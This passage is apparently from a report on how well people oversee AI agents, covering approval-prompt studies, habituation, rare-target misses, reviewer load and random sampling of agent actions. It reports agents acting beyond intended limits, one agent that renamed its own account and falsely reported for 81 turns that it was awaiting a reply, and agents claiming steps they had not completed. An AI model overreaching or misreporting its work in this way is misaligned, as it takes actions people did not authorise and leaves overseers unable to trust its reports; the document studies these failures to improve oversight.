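In the survey, 73.0% of respondents reported fully understanding their agents' behaviour and 24.3% reported partly understanding it, yet 62.6% had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial understanding or none. Their confidence often covered only what they could see, such as changed files and outputs, and one said they understood "only observable things".

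The 107 people who answered the questions on permissions could choose several descriptions of their habits, so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

| Reported habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
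| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |

People reported checking some requests more closely than others. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. More than half would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% would never allow a deletion.

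Such limits protect people only if they can recognise when a request crosses one. A respondent who would never let an agent read personal email may unknowingly approve a Python script that does so.

The survey probably overstates how careful people are. It relies on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues themselves suspect that more than a third of people have become less careful.

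### What approval rates can show

Usage data don't rely on self-report. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company considers a rate that high a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The rate alone can't establish that. Let *p* be the share of prompts that the approver ought to refuse, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. Then

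*approval rate* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer is checking prompts. If 3% of prompts deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. If only 0.1% deserve refusal, someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random without reading them also approves 97%, but misses 97% of the bad actions. If every action by the operations agent produced a prompt, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

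The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users may have changed.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, since it shows that the same product's users will reject some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan is written for a person to read, unlike most shell commands.

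Other figures from Anthropic show more directly that people want fewer prompts. By its count, 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told the software to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Even these choices may reflect deadlines more than trust. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. The researchers therefore warn against software that treats past approvals as a record of what the user wants.

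### An experiment with one dangerous prompt

To measure how much people miss, researchers have to know which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic arranged this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest.

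Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so 137 were caught by both and 110 by neither.

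| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands. Adding the human testers raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands. At the same rates, an employee who answered all 10,000 of the operations agent's weekly prompts, in addition to an automated reviewer, would stop one more overreach action about every 18 weeks.

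The testers added so little partly because they did worst on the commands the reviewer missed, where they were most needed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands the reviewer caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

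Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. If late swaps went mostly to people who worked quickly and so saw more prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had answered.

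Several features of the design may have made the testers do worse than employees would at work. They had no data of their own at risk, and a command that would be disastrous on a company's servers may seem unimportant in a test environment. They were also there to do a coding task, and nothing suggests that Anthropic asked them to look out for danger. Other features should have helped them. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a sensible next step.

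Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It reports the testers' miss rate, 86.4%, but not how often they refused harmless prompts. In a blog post the next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the commands.

Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

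The experiment shows what people did when approval prompts interrupted another task, and many companies rely on approvals given in those conditions. None of this evidence measures how well a careful approver could do. In March, Anthropic called its automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

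### Growing used to the prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. Psychologists' explanation is that the brain builds a model of a familiar sight and gives less attention to anything that matches it. Habituation can happen very quickly. In the brain-imaging study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

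An earlier experiment closely resembles Anthropic's. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), compared four frequencies of exposure and found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

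The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). The researchers secretly built an app store and asked students to use it to install and rank three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. They had passed a quiz on these rules and believed that a bad app could harm their own phones.

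The 102 students in the analysis rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, with different colours, symbols or animations. Attention also recovered somewhat after a day without warnings.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of the warnings were risky, so neither the number of warnings nor the rarity of danger can explain the decline. Repetition was enough to cause it, even though the students knew what to look for.

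Habituation could explain Anthropic's result. The dangerous command appeared in the same frame, with the same buttons, as all the earlier prompts, so a tester who had stopped reading prompts closely would approve it.

The size of the decline is also plausible. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning that looked the same multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973, which reduces the odds to 26% of their starting value over 50 warnings. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also reduces the odds to about 26% of their starting value. The match is partly luck, since one study lasted weeks and the other a single session, but it suggests that habituation alone could explain a decline of this size.

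### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. This low-prevalence effect occurs even among experts with unlimited time to look.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast-cancer screening service. Even then, only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read just those 100 scans in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers.

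Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so the signs were visible to people with this training. The two settings differed in how common cancer was, but the radiologists also knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them try less hard, not harder.

The effect can be much larger when the target is even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Overreach is similarly rare in the running example, at 0.1% of the agent's actions.

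One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for something they think unlikely. A person who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should refuse an action when

*P*(what they see | dangerous) / *P*(what they see | safe) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*c* / *d*)

Here *p* is the testers' estimate of how often prompts are dangerous, *c* is the loss from refusing a safe action, and *d* is the loss from approving a dangerous one. Suppose testers begin by treating every value of *p* as equally likely and learn only from the prompts they see. After *n* safe prompts, their estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in 7 after five prompts and one in 52 after fifty. After fifty safe prompts, they need evidence 8.5 times as strong to refuse an action as they did after five, even though *c* and *d* have not changed.

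A stricter standard should matter most in doubtful cases. Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command should recognise the danger even under a stricter standard, so the standard is unlikely to explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. But people also look less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. They stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking studies have found that they often never look directly at the rare target. A tester might likewise approve a command after reading only its first few words.

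Mind wandering may matter even more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked participants to search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses of the 60 people they retained, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If approval works the same way, a long run of safe prompts bores approvers, and they are thinking about something else when a dangerous one arrives.

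The people in Yan's trial who decided every action stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did. This may also be partly because overreach was more common in the trial, where it made up 7 of their 18 actions, and partly because supervising the assistant was their whole task.

Anthropic's experiment cannot separate habituation from the low-prevalence effect. Each tester saw a run of ordinary prompts and then one dangerous one, so the number of repetitions and the apparent rarity of danger rose together. An experiment could separate them by varying how many of the first 50 prompts were dangerous while keeping the total number of prompts and their appearance the same, though it would also have to account for tiredness. The experiments on rare targets used images, not commands, so the size of the effect for approval prompts is uncertain.

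Changing the appearance of prompts slowed habituation in Vance and colleagues' study, but it does not make danger more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as hard to reduce and notes that it also affects airport screeners. But *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they correct if they can change their last answer. Approvers seldom get that chance, because the agent normally runs a command as soon as they approve it.

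## Understanding a long chain of actions

A reviewer can read every command an agent ran and still misjudge the work, because the fault may be in how the commands work in combination. Suppose an employee asks the operations agent to refund every customer whose March order arrived late, except those already compensated. The agent takes four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
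| 1 | Searches the main warehouse's delivery records | A list of 212 customers with late orders |
| 2 | Searches past payments | 30 of those customers have already received compensation |
| 3 | Works out each refund from the order price | Amounts for 212 customers |
| 4 | Pays the refunds | 212 payments, all below €100 |

Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the agent never took the 30 customers off the list. The standing rules allow refunds under €100, so the software lets all 212 payments through.

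### What a reviewer has to keep track of

To catch this mistake, the employee has to remember the goal, including the exception at the end of the instruction. They need to know the state after each step, which here means who is on the list. They also need to see which earlier results each step depends on, because the agent ignored the result of step 2 when it carried out step 3. Finally, they have to consider what the agent did not do. If the company has a second warehouse with its own delivery records, the agent has also missed some late orders, which do not appear in the log.

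*From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of how people check an agent's work after a task, describes a similar missing link between steps. An agent had to identify new reviews but never used the existing reviews to do so. The final output looked fine, and participants could find the fault only in a view of the workflow, which showed the missing dependency between the two steps.

Losing track of the state can be just as misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those reports would think Alex was slow to answer.

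Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In the collection that supplied most of the runs, the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those an agent had received that evidence and not acted on it. A person reviewing such a run would often have the evidence they need, but it would be somewhere in the middle of a long record. These shares are approximate because an AI model classified the runs and the researchers did not have people repeat the classification.

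### How many facts people can relate at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford has studied how many variables people can consider at once when each one changes the effect of the others. For example, suppose customers complain more about late parcels than damaged ones, the gap is wider for expensive orders, and a high price widens the gap more for new customers than for existing ones. To understand this pattern, a person has to consider the type of problem, the price and the customer together.

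In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues gave bar graphs of invented data to 30 academics who were used to reading such data, and asked them to complete partial descriptions to match the graphs. The patterns involved two to five variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five the participants did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), their comments on the harder problems included "I kept losing information".

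People can still review some workflows with more than four steps. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) sets out the theory behind the experiment, in which the load of a task depends on its most complex single step. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but little capacity, because each step relates very few things. Likewise, someone can check 212 payments against a list of names one at a time.

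The limit applies when one judgement depends on several facts that interact. Whether a €90 refund is right might depend on the price, how late the parcel was, the customer's contract, any earlier compensation and whether the customer returned the goods. Even if each of these five facts could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations. Seeing all the facts on one screen does not remove the difficulty, as participants in the experiment had difficulty even with the graphs in view.

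People can get round the limit by splitting a judgement into parts and dealing with each in turn. A company can encourage this by writing its refund rules as a sequence of simple questions. People can also treat several things as one unit. An employee might think of steps 1 to 3 as "worked out who gets what", which makes the workflow easy to follow. But Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that this makes some of the relations inside the unit inaccessible, including, in this case, the missing link between steps 2 and 3.

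The experiment used unfamiliar problems to stop people from grouping things, so an experienced employee may cope with more. It had only 30 participants and involved no logs or agents. It therefore supports general caution about judgements that combine many facts, but does not establish how many steps or rules a reviewer can handle.

How people respond when a task exceeds their capacity may matter more than the exact limit. Halford said in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that a worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision. Participants in the experiment became less confident as the problems got harder, but people who check an agent's work often lack that warning.

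### Finding silent faults in an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run automatic checks on the agent's code, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a silent fault, which the checks did not detect. In the other two, the fault was visible, because the checks failed and a comment pointed it out. Participants could also read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

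One task was to turn a member's charges and refunds into a running total. The code silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but trying a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

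| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the fault another way | 2 |

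Participants did nothing in only a few of the 43 failures. In 23, they made an extra effort that was unlikely to expose the fault. Some asked the agent to check its own code without specifying what to look for. Others misread the evidence they had.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for the faults they missed as for those they fixed.

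Programming skill made a large difference. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap may be time spent fixing the fault after finding it, so making reviewers spend twice as long would not necessarily double the number of faults they catch.

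People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. Fading alertness alone cannot explain why that figure is also far below the roughly 39% that participants fixed when the silent fault came before the visible one. Chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

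Participants improved more clearly after feedback. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent faults in that round, and they fixed 51% in the next. They checked beyond the required tests about as often as before, but recognised the fault more often. Practice may explain some of this. One participant also said the results suggested "a trap in the questions", which is a clearer warning than people usually get in a real workplace.

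The results also varied greatly by task. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in a task about merging class times, where the code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. A different set of faults could therefore have produced a much higher or lower overall rate. Some participants said the stakes felt low. But the agent's first version was faulty in four of the six tasks, so participants did not have the difficulty of looking for rare faults.

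### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use their results to separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault.

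A company normally has evidence of at most the first two. It can ask employees whether they feel in control, or record that someone opened a file and spent six minutes on it before approving it. In the experiment, 65 of the 71 attempts included some checking beyond the required minimum, which would look diligent in an audit log. Fewer than half of those 65 ended with the fault fixed.

More detailed monitoring would not easily solve this. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, heart rate, breathing, typing and cursor movements. Neither eye movements nor physiological signals reliably distinguished successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught a fault and 43% when they missed it, so a productivity monitor might record careful reading as idleness.

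People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence for judging whether they had caught a fault, but only when comparing one person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the fault. Comparing ratings between people was of little use, because some people give high ratings to everything.

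### Long traces and short summaries

Programmers can run the code they are checking, but someone who asks an agent for information often has only an answer and a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

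In the first study, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. The traces were also sometimes wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

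Some participants also changed their goal after seeing partial results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six relevant recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". A reviewer who compares the result with the original instruction may then reject work that the person who gave it would accept.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and set out the assumptions it had made. The full trace was still available.

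| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the refund task would have the same weakness. It would show the agent finding late orders, checking past compensation, calculating amounts and paying them, which is a sensible process, but it would omit the detail that shows the agent did not follow that process properly.

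For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this design and others with the ordinary display.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new design and 35 (73%) with the old. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, a miss rate of 46%. The two extra correct judgements with the new design were on right answers, so the false-block rate fell slightly.

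The new design also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old design. The ticks may have contributed, because a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, but they followed the agent's own account.

### Automation bias and the loss of skill

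Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the system did not point it out, as when an employee never thinks of the second warehouse because the agent did not mention it. It also leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, as when the employee pays the 212 refunds because the agent reports that all of them qualify.

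Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on this problem and on complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. This fits the programming experiment, in which people treated a passed check as proof that the code was right even though the researchers had told them it was not.

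In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the abilities people need to supervise it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for problems and take over when something goes wrong. Dealing with an unusual problem requires a good understanding of the process, which people develop by running it and seeing the results. They get little of that experience once a machine runs the process. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant would rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would lack.

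The same could happen with refunds. An employee who processed them by hand for ten years knows that the second warehouse keeps separate records. Someone hired after the agent took over may not know this, and would not find it in the agent's log.

Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check decisions that a company gave to a computer because the computer makes them better. The person cannot redo the decisions at the computer's speed and can judge only whether they look acceptable. The person also lacks a feel for the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing, but an employee who receives an approval prompt halfway through an agent's work has to decide with little preparation.

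Some of this argument applies less well to office work, because a refund can usually wait while someone investigates, whereas a chemical reaction may not. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. There is also little direct evidence that supervising AI agents erodes skill. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but the researchers' experiment did not follow anyone over time. The argument is plausible, and a company could test it by having some employees process some refunds by hand each month, then comparing how well they and colleagues who don't do this spot the agent's mistakes.

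### Agents working in parallel

All of this becomes harder when a main agent divides the work among subordinate agents. The questionnaire for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring several coding agents, illustrates what the supervisor has to follow. Users report whether they knew what each agent was working on, noticed when one stalled or needed input, and understood how the pieces of work depended on each other. They also report whether agents worked on overlapping or conflicting parts of the code.

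Any two agents may interfere with each other, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents form ten pairs, and ten agents form 45. In the running example, one subordinate agent might delete old files from the supplier folder while another prepares emails that link to them. Each agent's log would look normal, and the employee would find the conflict only by comparing the two logs and noticing the order of events.

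The main agent can also pass on the wrong task. In one system that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent assembles a team of specialists and instructs them. About a fifth of the system's 59 failed runs went wrong at the start, mostly because the manager gave the team a garbled or different task. A user who then checked the specialists' work could find it competent even though it didn't address the original request.

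Even the final answer may not come from the agents. In 25 of 58 failed runs of another system, a content filter blocked the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search of the raw logs, so the count does not depend on an AI model's judgement. The people who labelled the collection blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25 failures.

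These were failed runs on research tasks, so they do not show how often such problems arise in companies. But they illustrate why a user who sees only the main agent's conversation and the result may not be able to trace an error. The user also needs to see the instructions each subordinate agent received and what it sent back.

### Would better explanations help?

The case for better explanations is reasonable. According to NASA lecture slides on automation, more automation brings greater problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems by helping people understand the situation. The workflow view in *From Review to Reuse* helped participants find missing branches and steps that the agent had connected wrongly. An employee who saw a diagram of the refund task with no line from step 2 to step 3 might well spot the mistake.

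The view was less useful when the error was in the content of a step. Participants still reached the wrong judgement in 8 of 23 sessions (35%) with the workflow available. A diagram can show that the agent used the list of past compensation, but someone has to check whether the list is right.

Explanations can also repeat the agent's mistakes. If an agent mistakenly reports that it has completed a step, presenting its account more clearly makes the error more convincing, as the green ticks may have done. Independent evidence avoids this problem. For the food order, the participant needed to see the basket itself, and for the refunds, an employee could look up the payment records of a few customers who had already received compensation.

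Some of the most useful information is what the agent failed to find or never tried. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted the display to distinguish requirements that the evidence contradicted from those for which the agent had found no evidence. But an agent can list only the gaps it has detected. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

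Making an agent easy to follow may also have drawbacks. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even when this is less efficient. Bainbridge also suspected that people might learn less about the process from a display that makes everything easy to absorb, because they remember information better when they have had to think about it.

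### Would more expert reviewers help?

Expertise clearly helps. The advanced programmers fixed more than three times as large a share of the silent faults as the beginners. Experts can also hold far more in mind than the usual limits, but only with material from their own field, because they recognise familiar patterns in it. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the working memory capacity of young adults at three to five meaningful items, but *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* (Campitelli, 2015) cites experiments in which experts remembered more than 80 items they had just seen.

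Even so, the advanced programmers missed 43% of the silent faults in short pieces of code. Halford's participants were experienced with the kind of data they saw but could not relate five variables. Halford told the University of Queensland (1998) that overloaded decision makers typically have the knowledge and skills they need but struggle because one decision requires them to combine too much. A second reviewer may not be enough either, since Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

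A company also has to decide which expertise it needs. An engineer could read the agent's code and see that step 3 uses the wrong list, but may not know that the second warehouse exists. The head of refunds would know about the warehouse but might not be able to read the code. In the billing task, the decisive test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which takes little programming skill once someone has thought of it. The equivalent test for the operations agent is to pick a customer who had already been compensated and check whether the agent paid them again. The head of refunds is well placed to think of that test and could run it without reading the trace.

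## How much people can review, and which cases to sample

A reviewer might take three minutes to pick one customer who had already received compensation and check for a second payment. The operations agent takes 10,000 actions a week, so spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours, the full working week of more than 12 people. A company that won't pay for this has to decide how much its people can review properly and which actions they should check.

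### Load and queues

A reviewer's load is *ρ* = *λs*, where *λ* is the number of cases that arrive per hour and *s* is the average review time in hours. The reviewer can keep up only while *ρ* is below 1. At three minutes a case, one person can finish at most 20 an hour.

Delays become long well before that point, because cases arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, cases arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average wait before a review starts is then

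*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

| Cases per hour | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Going from 16 cases an hour to 19 lengthens the wait from 12 minutes to almost an hour. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise by the same proportion.

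A sudden surge of alerts is even harder to review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear, although they accept that staff could work faster in an emergency.

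When a queue builds up, either the agents wait or the reviewer hurries. Anthropic, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, reports that its staff's sessions with Claude already spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. Hurrying is tempting because it can shorten waits so much. If the reviewer in the last row of the table spends two minutes on each case instead of three, the average wait falls from 57 minutes to about three and a half. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see a large improvement, even if the reviewer now misses more problems.

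### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can control, which they called fan-out:

*fan-out* = (unattended time / attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably without the person, and attention time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Suppose an office agent works for 12 minutes between requests and each request takes the employee 3 minutes. The fan-out, or the number of agents one employee can handle, is 12/3 + 1, which is five. The employee deals with each agent in turn while the other four work, and finishes with the fifth after 15 minutes, when the first needs attention again.

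The formula assumes that the requests arrive in perfect rotation. With five agents the employee has no spare time, so any irregularity makes an agent wait. If both times vary as widely as in the queue model above, each request waits an average of 3.7 minutes before the employee gets to it. The five agents then complete about as much work as four that never wait.

It also leaves out the time people need to switch between tasks. If the employee needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the attention time is five minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.4. Careful checking reduces it further. Participants in the programming experiment took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught a silent fault. If each check took that long, one person could supervise only two agents.

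The most serious problem is measuring unattended time. For a robot, it ends when performance drops below an acceptable level. For an office agent, the easiest thing to measure is the time until the next approval prompt, but an agent that overreaches under an allow rule doesn't trigger a prompt. The agent that renamed its own account and then waited for a reply would have appeared to need no attention. Fan-out calculated from prompts therefore estimates how many agents one person can keep busy, which may be many more than that person can oversee.

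### Checking a random sample

If people can't review everything, they can review a sample. In a random sample, every action has the same chance of selection. Let *p* be the share of actions that are overreach and *n* the number of actions checked. If each action is an independent draw, the chance that the sample includes at least one overreach action is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the running example, *p* is 0.001, so 300 random checks have a 26% chance of including at least one overreach action. Even a perfect reviewer would find none in about three weeks out of four. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks.

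Reviewers also miss some of the bad actions they see. If they recognise a share *d* of them, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. If they recognise about 40%, as in the programming experiment, they need to check about 7,500 actions, three quarters of the agent's total, for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one.

| Random checks | Sample includes overreach | Reviewer who recognises 40% catches some | Time at 3 minutes each |
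|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 11% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 70% | 150 hours |
| 7,500 | 99.9% | 95% | 375 hours |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers, putting the number of checks needed at about 3/*p*. A 95% chance of finding something means a 5% chance of finding nothing, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

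By the same rule, if *n* random checks find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of overreach is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 overreach actions a week instead of 10. If the reviewer recognises only 40% of overreach actions (*d* = 0.4), the limit rises to 3/(*nd*), or 2.5%, which is 250 a week.

An average recognition rate can hide kinds of overreach that reviewers almost never recognise. Suppose the reviewer recognises half of the ten overreach actions 75% of the time each, and the other half 5% of the time each. The average is still 40%, and 7,500 checks still have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten. But the chance of catching at least one of the harder five is only 17%.

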